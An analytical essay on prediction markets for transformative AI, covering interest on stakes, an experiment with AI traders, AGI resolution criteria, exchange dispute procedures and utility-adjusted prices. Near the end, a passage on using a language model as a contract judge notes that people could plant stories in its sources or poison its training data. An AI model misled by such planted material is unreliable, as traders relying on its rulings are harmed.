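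Interest helps much less if the trader can earn more elsewhere than a bond pays. Maresca assumes that American shares return 10% a year on average. The next table repeats the calculation for a trader who can earn that 10% and for a skilled trader who can earn 25%.

| What the trader could earn elsewhere | Band with no interest | Band with 3.50% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.6 to 19.5 cents | 2.0 to 4.3 cents |
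| 10% a year | 1.2 to 39.1 cents | 1.5 to 27.7 cents |
| 25% a year | 0.7 to 67.9 cents | 0.8 to 61.9 cents |

The lower rows somewhat exaggerate the problem. Shares return more than bonds partly because they are riskier, so a trader shouldn't demand the full 10% from a No contract that is almost sure to pay. But traders with limited money still have to choose between the contract and shares, and many would rather own shares. Hanson's suggestion that traders stake shares instead of cash would help these people more than interest does.

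No market longer than about a year and a half had both opened and closed since the exchanges began paying interest, so Maresca tested the effect of interest in an experiment. His traders were copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. Each market had ten traders, five instructed to accept a lot of risk and five a moderate amount. Each trader started with $10,000 and the results of 200 random draws from an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%, enough to estimate that probability to within a few percentage points. The traders traded for ten rounds, then divided their remaining cash between a safe investment at 4% a year and a risky one at 10%. Maresca ran 100 markets under each set of conditions.

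| | Payoff in 4 days, no interest | Payoff in 2 years, no interest | Payoff in 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Trading volume | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |
| Gap between buying and selling price | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait made prices only 0.7 points less accurate, about a tenth of what Antweiler's model predicts, and paying interest removed most of that loss. Participation fell much more. Without interest, traders put less than a quarter as much of their wealth into the two-year market as into the four-day one.

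The small pricing error is consistent with the no-trade band. For an event with a 5% chance and a two-year wait, the band runs from about 4.6 to 12 cents. Prices in the experiment mostly stayed near the lower end because all ten traders had good information and no enthusiasts pushed prices up. Traders in an AGI market would lack such information, and many would be enthusiasts who could bid prices higher.

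Maresca suggests that the larger errors Page and Clemen found may partly reflect the greater uncertainty of distant events. But uncertainty alone can't explain poor calibration. If traders know very little about a group of events but correctly account for how little they know, 20% of the events they price at 20 cents should still happen. A better explanation is that real traders tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a tendency GPT-5.2 may not share.

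Several costs also remain when exchanges pay interest. The exchanges can change their rates at any time (Kalshi was paying 3.25% in February 2026), whereas a five-year bond has a fixed rate. Fees widen the band by two cents if each side pays one cent. In Whelan's model, from *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, fees also take a larger share of the stake from people who back unlikely events, and a fee charged only on winnings can move the price away from the true probability.

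The exchange might also fail before it pays. Kalshi opened in 2021, so traders who hold a five-year contract must trust it for about as long as it has existed. If a trader sees a 1% chance each year of losing her whole stake this way, her band widens from 2.0–4.3 cents to 1.9–9.0 cents.

### Where the money goes instead

Sport accounted for two thirds of all trades on Kalshi up to the end of 2025 and three quarters of all contracts, by Le's count. Fans enjoy betting on it, and it also suits professional traders because the bets settle the same day. Suppose a trader makes 1% on each bet and can reinvest her whole stake every week. She earns 68% a year and has 13 times her original stake after five years. A five-year contract would have to return 13 times her stake to match that. In practice she would run out of good bets as her stake grew, but while it is small she has little reason to buy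 the five-year contract.

Professional traders also need someone to win money from. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* covers July 2021 to May 2026 and finds that ordinary users were largely betting against professional traders with sophisticated methods. The users' losses pay for the research that keeps popular markets accurate. Professionals can't earn that income from a long-term contract that few ordinary people trade, even if its price is badly wrong.

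The exchange has similar reasons to prefer short questions. If it charges a fee on every trade, it earns a fee each time a trader bets the same dollar on another game, but it may earn only one fee in five years from a dollar held in a five-year contract.

More money wouldn't necessarily correct a long-dated price either. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices in trades of more than 100 contracts (*b* = 1.74) were further from the true frequencies than prices in single-contract trades (*b* = 1.19). He couldn't confirm the pattern on Polymarket, and in sport there was almost no difference.

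### When everyone updates slowly

A market can also be wrong because its traders expect the wrong thing, and interest on stakes doesn't fix that. Forecasters have made several large errors about AI by underestimating progress. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament implied that a dollar would buy about 1.7 times as much computing performance after three years. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2023 to 2025, the figure is 3.4 times. Cotra, who works on AI full time, greatly underestimated progress in algorithms.

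Three years of prices aren't enough to judge a forecast that runs for decades, and the shortage of 2026 has since pushed rents in the opposite direction. Still, the errors suggest that skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't carry over fully to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from the summer of 2026, makes the same point, noting that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

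Figures about AI also go out of date quickly. Metaculus estimated that the code companies add around a language model to improve its forecasts was worth nine months of progress in the models themselves. By the summer of 2026 that estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that it was too low.

In principle, a market should correct such errors faster than a panel, because anyone who notices one can profit from it. Kalshi's record on this is mixed. At the end of July 2024, the Federal Reserve signaled that it would probably cut its interest rate in September. Diercks and colleagues show that forecasts from futures dropped sharply, while Kalshi's moved more gradually, much like the survey of professionals. But in April 2025, Kalshi's forecast for June fell less than the others and turned out to be more accurate.

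If other people update slowly, a trader can profit from a long contract without waiting for it to pay out. Suppose she thinks most people underestimate AI, and she buys Yes at 5 cents on a contract that pays out in 2036. If new models change people's minds within a year and the price rises to 15 cents, she can sell for triple her money and will have given up very little interest. But she is then betting on when other people will change their minds, and she can lose money on a contract that would eventually have paid her. This kind of trade also helps only when the price is too low. If an event with a 2% chance is priced at 15 cents, a buyer of No can gain at most 15 cents on a stake of 85 cents, however quickly others change their minds.

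### AI systems as traders

AI systems have started to take over the research that human traders do. Astral Codex Ten tried one built by FutureSearch, asking it for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and answered 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The question won't resolve for 14 years, so nobody knows yet whether any of these forecasts is right. The agreement between the two systems is weak evidence, since they may well have relied on similar models and the same web pages.

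On shorter-term questions, the best AI systems forecast almost as well as the best people. Astral Codex Ten extrapolated Metaculus's scores to July 2026 and put the best AI systems at about 31 points and top professional forecasters at 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would catch up around the start of 2027. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In the summer round it had fallen to about 40th when Astral Codex Ten checked, so luck plays a large part. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be and people are already close to that limit.

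Some of these systems already trade. The founder of Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Nobody seems to have audited the claim. He added that he couldn't do it again, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and competitors were fighting over the rest.

Cheap research matters most in small markets. Somebody who spends $100,000 studying a question needs a big market to earn it back, while somebody who spends $8 can profit when only a few hundred dollars are at stake. AI traders could therefore find it worthwhile to price many neglected questions about AI, at least those that resolve within a few months.

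Traders with AI forecasts would still have to wait years for the money on long contracts. Suppose an AI system finds that a five-year contract priced at 15 cents has only a 2% chance of paying out. The system's owner could buy 100,000 No contracts at 85 cents each, for $85,000, and expect to receive $98,000 after five years. But the same money in a 4% bond would grow to about $103,000, so she buys the bond and the contract's price stays at 15 cents. If the exchange pays 3.50% a year on her position, she collects at least another $15,000 or so over the five years, and the bet is better than the bond. In this example, she uses the $8 forecast only to choose a side, and the interest is her reason to make the trade that corrects the price.

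Maresca's experiment fits this account, since all of his traders were AI systems that received their information free. When the payoff was two years away and stakes earned no interest, the final price was 2.3 points from the traders' average estimate, compared with 1.6 points when the payoff was four days away. The traders' estimates were roughly right, but they were less willing to bet on them when the payoff was distant.

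For now, success in short markets also gives the owners of the best AI traders a reason to avoid long ones. A trader who can earn 25% a year from quick trades wouldn't bet against an event with a 2% chance in a five-year market until the event's contract rose above 60 cents, even with the interest Kalshi pays. This should change if AI traders compete away the profits in short markets. Long contracts would then look more attractive, because the owners would have spare money and no better option than a return slightly above a bond's.

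It's also unclear how far to trust the systems' forecasts on such questions. Astral Codex Ten asked both systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system answered 1% and Preseen's answered 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, concluded that the question was too different from those used to test the systems. He has an obvious motive to reject the answers, but he's right about the testing, which has mostly used elections, wars and other events that resolve within a year or so. Anyone who trusts the systems anyway can ask them directly for a few dollars, instead of waiting for their owners to tie up money in a market.

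## How can a contract establish that transformative AI has arrived?

When a contract on transformative AI ends, someone has to decide whether transformative AI has arrived. Question writers have tried measuring economic growth, giving the AI a set of tests, waiting for a company to announce AGI, polling a panel of experts, and appointing a council to judge. Each method can give a wrong or late answer, and forecasters' median dates range from 2028 to 2050 depending on the method.

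### Economic growth

Economic growth is the most direct test, because transformative AI is defined by its effects on the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes a Metaculus question on whether world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. The question distinguishes a gradual takeoff from a sudden one, and forecasters leaned towards gradual. World output was then growing about 3.5% a year, which doubles it roughly every 20 years, and doubling it in four would take 19% a year. The question doesn't cover when the doubling will happen, but an exchange could write a contract on the four-year doubling alone, which would pay if world output doubles within any four years up to 2040.

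That contract would pay late. If the world economy started growing 19% a year in January 2034, it would finish doubling at the end of 2037, and statisticians would publish their first estimates in 2038. A trader who had correctly picked 2034 would not be paid until then.

A one-year threshold, such as the 15% growth in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, is quicker but easier to trigger by accident. If a war cut world output by a quarter and the economy recovered over the next two years, it would grow by more than 15% each year even without AI. The contract should therefore require output to be 15% above its previous peak.

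Statisticians also revise their figures. They might first report growth of 15.2% and correct it to 14.6% a year later, after the exchange has paid. Kalshi faced a small version of this problem in March 2025 with a market on how many people had watched the Oscars. Its rules required it to use the number a major news source published. The New York Times printed a figure a few minutes after the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and then a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid on the earlier figure, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, and traders who had been right about the audience lost. A growth contract could wait for a revised estimate, but at 4% interest, waiting two more years would reduce the value of the winner's payout by about 7.5%.

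GDP can also miss some of what AI changes. If AI made good legal advice almost free, people would spend less on lawyers, and GDP would rise only as far as statisticians could estimate the value of that advice. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy and hosted on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, instead measures how many fewer hours of work people would need in a later year to produce everything they produced in 2023. By this measure, technology has automated perhaps 95% of the secretarial work of 1960, because managers now write their own emails. This is closer to what people mean by AI transforming work, but nobody publishes such a figure, and according to the list, each answer might take a small research project.

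### A bundle of tests

Metaculus's two best-known questions about AGI list tests that a single AI system must pass, rather than using economic statistics. Metaculus's *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the easier question, which the site later renamed to ask about "weakly general AI". The harder question asks about the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money copy with the same terms.

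| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the AI |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) and a score in the top quarter on the SAT's math section | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
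| Programming | None | 90% of interview-level problems right at the first attempt |
| Other | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions |

Both questions require the system to be "unified", so a developer can't pass by combining four specialized programs. The system must be able, for example, to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game.

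Precise tests can become outdated. The easier question requires that the AI saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training. That was a sensible precaution in 2020, but AI companies now train their models on much of the internet, which almost certainly contains more than ten. A literal reading of the rule could disqualify every leading model, even one with a perfect score. The question also requires the AI to learn an old video game in under 100 hours, and AI companies have little commercial reason to teach a general model to do that. The question could therefore stay open long after AI has surpassed the abilities it was supposed to measure.

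The model car requirement creates the same difficulty for the harder question. A system that did nearly all office work better than people would fail if it lacked good robot hands. A system could also pass every test and still fall short of what most people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, though only seven people had traded. Its creator will resolve it based on whether he feels comfortable calling the system that passes AGI.

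However, either question can also resolve without anyone running the tests, based on a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass, or on a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. These clauses keep a question from staying open forever because a test was never run, but the outcome then depends on the developers' claim or the opinion of three people rather than on a measurement.

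### A company's announcement

Kalshi and Polymarket have relied on an AI company's own announcement from the start. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, which the crypto wallet Solflare also carries, has a one-sentence rule. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the contract pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and Kalshi verifies the outcome using OpenAI as its source. In April 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

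A newer Kalshi contract covers every company and has much stricter wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Calling a system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" doesn't count. In June 2026 traders put the chance of such a statement at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These prices imply a 19% chance of an announcement in 2029 if there has been none before then, but only a 7% chance in 2030 if there has still been none. It's hard to think of a reason for such a drop, so at least one of the prices was probably stale.

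Polymarket accepts an announcement from OpenAI or an "official representative", and also uses a consensus of credible reporting. Its contract for 2025 drew about 1,000 traders and $358,000 in volume, according to the trade tracker Struct, and No shares sold for 99.9 cents in the last trades. Polymarket then listed the same question for 2026.

OpenAI came close to declaring that it had reached AGI on 3 September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He ended the briefing by welcoming everyone to the AGI era.

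Under Kalshi's rule for any company, Brockman's statement should not count, because he gave a personal opinion and never said that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The statement has a better chance of counting under Kalshi's one-sentence rule for OpenAI, because a company president speaking at a launch could be "announcing" something. Polymarket's wording most favors Yes, because Brockman is plainly an official representative and he said that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived.

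Press coverage doesn't settle the matter either. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, supports Yes, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* stresses that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. Four days later, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported that bettors were still pricing the chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2027. The remark by Huang, who runs Nvidia, raises a similar difficulty for the any-company contract, because saying that AGI has arrived isn't the same as saying that Nvidia has developed it.

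The larger problem is that the announcer has its own reasons to speak or stay silent. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* describes how OpenAI used to owe Microsoft a share of its revenue until somebody judged that it had reached AGI. A declaration could have saved OpenAI a lot of money, but it could also have started a dispute with its biggest partner. On 27 April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 whatever happened to the technology, which left OpenAI much freer to use the term. The agreement may well have changed the chance that the Kalshi contract would pay, without any change in the AI systems themselves.

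OpenAI can also choose what it means by AGI. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly set a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Brockman used neither test, and Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations.

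Employees may know about an announcement weeks ahead, and an executive can decide to make one. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reports that companies are trying to stop staff from betting on confidential information, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, settled a market himself at the end of a call with investors. He read out a list of words, including "Bitcoin" and "Web3", because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. Astral Codex Ten notes that the market held only about $50,000, and Armstrong said he was joking.

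### Experts and councils

A panel of outside experts has less to gain from declaring AGI than the company that built it. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most members of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. To qualify, an AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the spring of 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. The median forecast for the year, if it does happen by then, was 2050.

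The date depends on when the median panelist is convinced, which could be years after the AI arrives. The phrase "every occupation" also makes it easy for a skeptic to hold out, since there will probably be some job, perhaps a judge's or a diplomat's, in which nobody has tested AI fairly. Few of today's members will still be serving in 2050, so whoever picks their successors will influence the result. If people could trade on the vote, the panel would need rules against members betting on it.

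Votes of this kind already settle credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay if a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of large market participants vote on whether it has defaulted. Many defaults are much easier to recognize than AGI, but a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* reports that critics accuse the committees of secrecy, inconsistent rulings and conflicts of interest.

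A resolution council is a standing body that investigates a question and publishes its best estimate. Many of the questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* are about what such a council would estimate, for example the computation in the largest training run by January 2030 or the share of GDP that will go to salaries in 2040. A panel only has to vote, whereas a council could pay for the research its answer needs. It could also rule on the labor measure above, which will never have an official statistic.

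But the council's judgment may be no better than the traders'. The list marks some questions as too difficult to resolve, including how long it will take to go from automating 15% of labor to 60%. Another question on the list is how much risk of human extinction would come from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. According to the list, a council wouldn't necessarily know more about this than the forecasters did, so its ruling would only add one more opinion. A council would do better with quantities that are hard to measure but have a true value, such as hours of work. The council would also need money and trusted members for as long as the contract runs.

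### How far the wording moves the date

These are the latest forecasts under each wording:

| Question | Who answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi traders, June 2026 | 71% before 2030 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi traders, April 2026 | 44% before 2030 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | Median August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
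| Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

On Metaculus, the forecast date differs by about four years depending on which tests the question uses. Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, probably many of them the same people, so most of this gap must come from the definitions. At the Institute, two groups answered the same question, and their medians differ by three years because the forecasters were different.

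Differences in wording and in who answers both contribute to the gap of about 18 years between Metaculus's harder question and the Institute's experts, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes. The Institute's standard is much higher, and it adds the time a panel takes to agree. Metaculus's forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to answer this one. To separate the two effects, the same people would have to answer both questions. For example, if the experts gave 2034 for Metaculus's tests, nearly all of the gap would come from the wording.

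The Institute's median is also conditional. An expert might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. She would then put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050, so her unconditional median would be later. Manifold's copy of the harder Metaculus question showed an expected year of 2036. This is an average, which a few very late guesses can pull well above the median.

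A company seems more likely to announce AGI before 2030 than to build a system that passes a set test for it. Kalshi traders gave a 71% chance that some company would claim AGI before 2030. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 and a 25% chance by late November 2027. Those figures imply roughly a 36% chance by the start of 2030. The median had barely moved by July 2026. Kalshi traders and Metaculus forecasters are different groups, but the gap makes sense if many people expect a company to claim AGI before its system can assemble the model car that the Metaculus question requires.

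The forecast for weakly general AI has a more confusing history. Its median was 2036 in February 2021. By the end of August 2025 it had moved to April 2027, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), but in July 2026 it was later again, at August 2028. Forecasters appear to have lost confidence in AI during a year of rapid progress.

Forecasters probably didn't become more pessimistic. The median date can move later simply because nobody has yet passed the tests, or tried to. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by January 2026 and a 75% chance that it would resolve by June 2030. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates and the median at the time gives about a 36% chance of resolution by late July 2026. The question hadn't resolved by then, and removing that 36% while keeping the remaining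 probabilities in proportion moves the median to July 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so forecasters had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic.

### The Olympiad bet

Even two people who agree to bet may have different events in mind. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put an 8% chance on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. But Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the Olympiad in question, while Yudkowsky's was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on their disagreement and would resolve to Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

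By early 2025, OpenAI's newest models looked good enough to attempt the 2024 problems. One trader thought a gold-medal score would count if OpenAI confirmed the model hadn't seen the problems. He noted that Metaculus accepted this kind of evidence for a similar question on the Informatics Olympiad. Another trader quoted the words "built before the IMO" and bought 10,000 mana of No. Others explained that the condition was there because a model trained after an exam may have read the answers.

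Christiano eventually said in the discussion that he would judge by the 2025 problems alone. The market's description still listed 2023 and 2024 as qualifying years, but no AI built in time for those Olympiads had won gold. Google DeepMind's system had come closest, reaching silver level in 2024.

The argument mattered because the price was above 80%. Suppose a trader was 95% sure that an AI would win gold if the 2024 problems counted and 75% sure if only the 2025 problems did. If she thought there was a 40% chance that the 2024 problems counted, the contract was worth 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 75, or 83 cents, to her. Christiano's comment would have lowered that to 75 cents without giving her any new information about AI.

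In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores on that year's problems, and the market resolved on 9 December. Relying on its two judges worked because they were well known, active online and willing to answer a stranger's question about a three-year-old bet. A contract that runs until 2040 needs terms that can be applied without them.

### One model, two scores

Astra's launch raised the same kind of problem with a benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People solve essentially all of these environments. Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

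Business Standard explains that the model was the same in both runs. In its standard test, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, deletes the AI's reasoning after every move so that it can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The higher score came from using what the foundation calls a provider adapter, which let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

Suppose an exchange had listed contracts on this benchmark, to resolve at the end of September 2026:

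| The contract pays if an AI scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 60% | Yes in either setup |
| Above 90% on ARC Prize's standard test | No |
| Above 90% in any setup that ARC Prize reports | Yes |
| Above 90%, with no setup named | The exchange has to choose |

A contract that paid one cent per percentage point would have been worth either 62.7 or 99.9 cents, depending on the setup. On a strike ladder that didn't name a setup, traders would have agreed about thresholds below 62.7% but disputed every threshold from there to 99.9%.

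A contract about the rate of progress should use the standard test, because otherwise a jump from 62.7% to 99.9% caused only by a change of harness would look like an advance in AI. But if a contract is about whether any AI system can do what people do here, it seems odd to take away the system's memory. The best solution is to list two contracts, one using the standard test and one allowing memory. The difference between their prices would show how much traders think memory matters.

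Even so, the benchmark would not be a test for AGI. ARC Prize says the 99.9% is not proof of AGI, because the benchmark's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

### How exchanges settle disputes

Kalshi's staff would have made the choice on that exchange. A rule change that Kalshi submitted to the CFTC also lets it divide the money between the two sides as it considers fair when missing data or another problem leaves the outcome uncertain. It did roughly this after Cardi B's appearance at the Super Bowl, when it paid both sides the last traded price. A trader who had bet on Yes complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. According to Steptoe, the agency distanced itself, saying that exchanges write their own rulebooks.

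Settling a contract on AGI at the last price would be risky, because traders who expected an ambiguous outcome would know that the final trades might decide everyone's payout. Someone who held 100,000 Yes contracts would gain $10,000 by pushing the price up ten cents just before the freeze. The average price over the last month would be harder to manipulate.

To settle a contract on Polymarket, somebody first proposes an outcome and posts a bond, which they lose if the proposal turns out to be wrong. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), only approved users can propose an outcome for that contract. If nobody objects within a set time, the proposal stands and Polymarket pays. Anyone who objects must also post a bond. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA cryptocurrency vote on it.

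The vote rewards people for siding with the majority, but voters have no obvious answer to settle on for a question such as whether Brockman's remark was an announcement. ClearMarket adds that the contract lists several sources but doesn't specify which one prevails if they conflict. Voters would probably look to Polymarket, which sometimes publishes its own opinion. Astral Codex Ten reports that voters almost always follow that opinion.

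In March 2025, traders holding Yes on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States took advantage of this by calling for a vote while Polymarket's employees were out of the office. They argued that a collapsed agreement from February should count. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to Yes. Voters had correctly predicted how others would vote, and the final vote was 99% for Yes, which was the wrong answer.

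### When the price forecasts the ruling

Polymarket's markets on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit show how this affects a price. Zelensky had vowed to dress in military style until the war ended. At the Pope's funeral he wore a dark jacket that most news organizations didn't call a suit, and UMA's voters ruled No. He then wore something similar to a NATO summit, and the BBC and others did call that a suit. According to a16z crypto, the market first resolved to Yes, then flipped to No after UMA holders disputed the result. a16z crypto puts the bets at over $200 million, while Astral Codex Ten says over $100 million.

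Once Zelensky had appeared in public, everyone could see what he was wearing, so any later price between zero and a dollar was a forecast of the vote. The vote depended on earlier rulings, on the words journalists chose, and on whether large holders of the currency had bets of their own, so being good at predicting Ukrainian politics gave traders no advantage.

Even a contract with a clear rule can settle on the wrong answer. In November 2025 people bet on the date when the US government shutdown would end, and the contract named the Office of Personnel Management's website as its source. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th. The exchange followed its rules, and everyone who had correctly predicted the 12th lost because the result also depended on when the office updated its website.

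Some people have changed the source that decides a contract. A contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. Polymarket paid the holders of Yes shares, and the institute corrected the map, called the change unapproved and fired a staff member. A contract on an AI benchmark would similarly depend on whoever can edit the benchmark's leaderboard.

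Traders in an AGI contract may be as uncertain about the ruling as they are about AI. Suppose that after the Astra launch a trader saw a 20% chance that Polymarket would count Brockman's remark and, if it didn't, a 30% chance that OpenAI would make an unmistakable announcement before the end of the year. A Yes share was then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 cents. Nearly half of that price comes from a possible vote about a remark Brockman had already made, but a newspaper would report it as a 44% chance that OpenAI announces AGI in 2026. The price also doesn't directly measure what Astra can do.

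### How common are disputes?

Astral Codex Ten argues that people make too much of these stories. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, so a few are bound to go wrong, and losing traders complain even when nothing has gone wrong. Of the disputes it collected, it classes only the mineral deal as a real breakdown of the voting system and the others as honest disagreements about unclear rules. Even 30 serious disputes a month would affect only one market in 200.

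This is a good defense of prediction markets in general, because most of those six thousand markets depend on a score, a price or a vote count. Somebody who reads the price of a contract on next week's football game can safely ignore the chance of a strange ruling. An AGI contract is more like the contracts on suits, invasions and performances, where the exchange has to decide what a word means. It would also stay open for years, leaving more time for the meaning to shift and for a company to say something that only partly meets the contract's terms.

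Exchanges can write longer rules, and Polymarket's staff have told Astral Codex Ten's author that they spend much of their time doing so. Kalshi's list of phrases that don't count as announcing AGI, for example, would have settled whether Brockman's remark counted. But nobody can list every case in advance. The author suggests having language models write the rules because they would readily produce pages of unlikely situations, though one might eventually make something up.

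a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investors Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and proposes that AI should decide the outcome. When the exchange opened a contract, it would fix the exact version of a language model, the instructions the model would receive and the sources it could consult, and record them on a blockchain where nobody could change them. At the end, the model would read the sources and rule. It would own no UMA coins, and nobody could bribe it. Traders could also study it before they bet. With access to the model, they could show it an invented remark like Brockman's a hundred times and count how often it ruled Yes.

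The proposal lists several weaknesses. The model might misread an article or invent a fact. Someone could plant stories in the sources, or try to get misleading text into the model's training data years ahead. If every contract had a different judge, traders would find it harder to compare prices. The proposal's defense is that a judge doesn't have to be perfect as long as traders can predict its mistakes. That protects traders, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know when AI will transform the economy, because the price can be an accurate forecast of a wrong ruling.

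An AI judge has further problems when the question is about AI. A 2026 model used to rule in 2040 would have no information about the intervening years except what its sources contained, so it might easily accept a claim that any informed person of the time would find absurd. The exchange would also need a copy of the model that still ran, which rules out most of the best models because their makers keep them private and retire them when newer versions arrive. OpenAI would also have a conflict of interest if its own model had to judge whether it had built AGI.

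## What does a price mean if the event changes what money is worth?

Even if a contract has perfect rules and an honest judge, its price can be far from the probability of the event. The two are equal only if an extra dollar is worth the same to traders whether or not the event happens. That is roughly true for next December's chip rents but probably false for transformative AI, which could make the winner of a bet so rich that the payout hardly matters to her, or so poor that she badly needs it.

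### From probability to price

Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives by the contract's deadline. Let *a* be the value to a trader of an extra dollar if it arrives, and *b* the value of an extra dollar if it doesn't. If she buys Yes at a price of *q*, she has a probability *p* of gaining 1 − *q* dollars and a probability 1 − *p* of losing *q* dollars. She breaks even when *p* × *a* × (1 − *q*) equals (1 − *p*) × *b* × *q*, which gives

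*q* = *p*·*a* / (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*)

Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the same rule for any number of outcomes. Each outcome's price is its probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome, scaled so that the prices add up to one. If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and the price is *p*.

If the trader puts the probability of transformative AI at 30% and thinks a dollar will be worth one fifth as much to her afterward, the formula gives 0.06/0.76, so she would pay at most about 8 cents.

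A factor of one fifth isn't extreme. Economists often assume that a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, so AI would only have to make the trader five times richer. Adjusting the payout for inflation wouldn't help, because she would be richer even after inflation.

### People who would pay too much

AI could also make the trader poorer. A translator who expects to lose her work to AI would need money most in the years after it arrived. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, she would pay up to 46 cents for a contract with a 30% chance of paying out, because it would insure her against losing her work.

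| Value of a dollar if AI arrives, relative to its value if it doesn't | Price if the probability is 30% | Probability if the price is 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 8 cents | 68% |
| Half | 18 cents | 46% |
| The same | 30 cents | 30% |
| Double | 46 cents | 18% |
| Five times | 68 cents | 8% |

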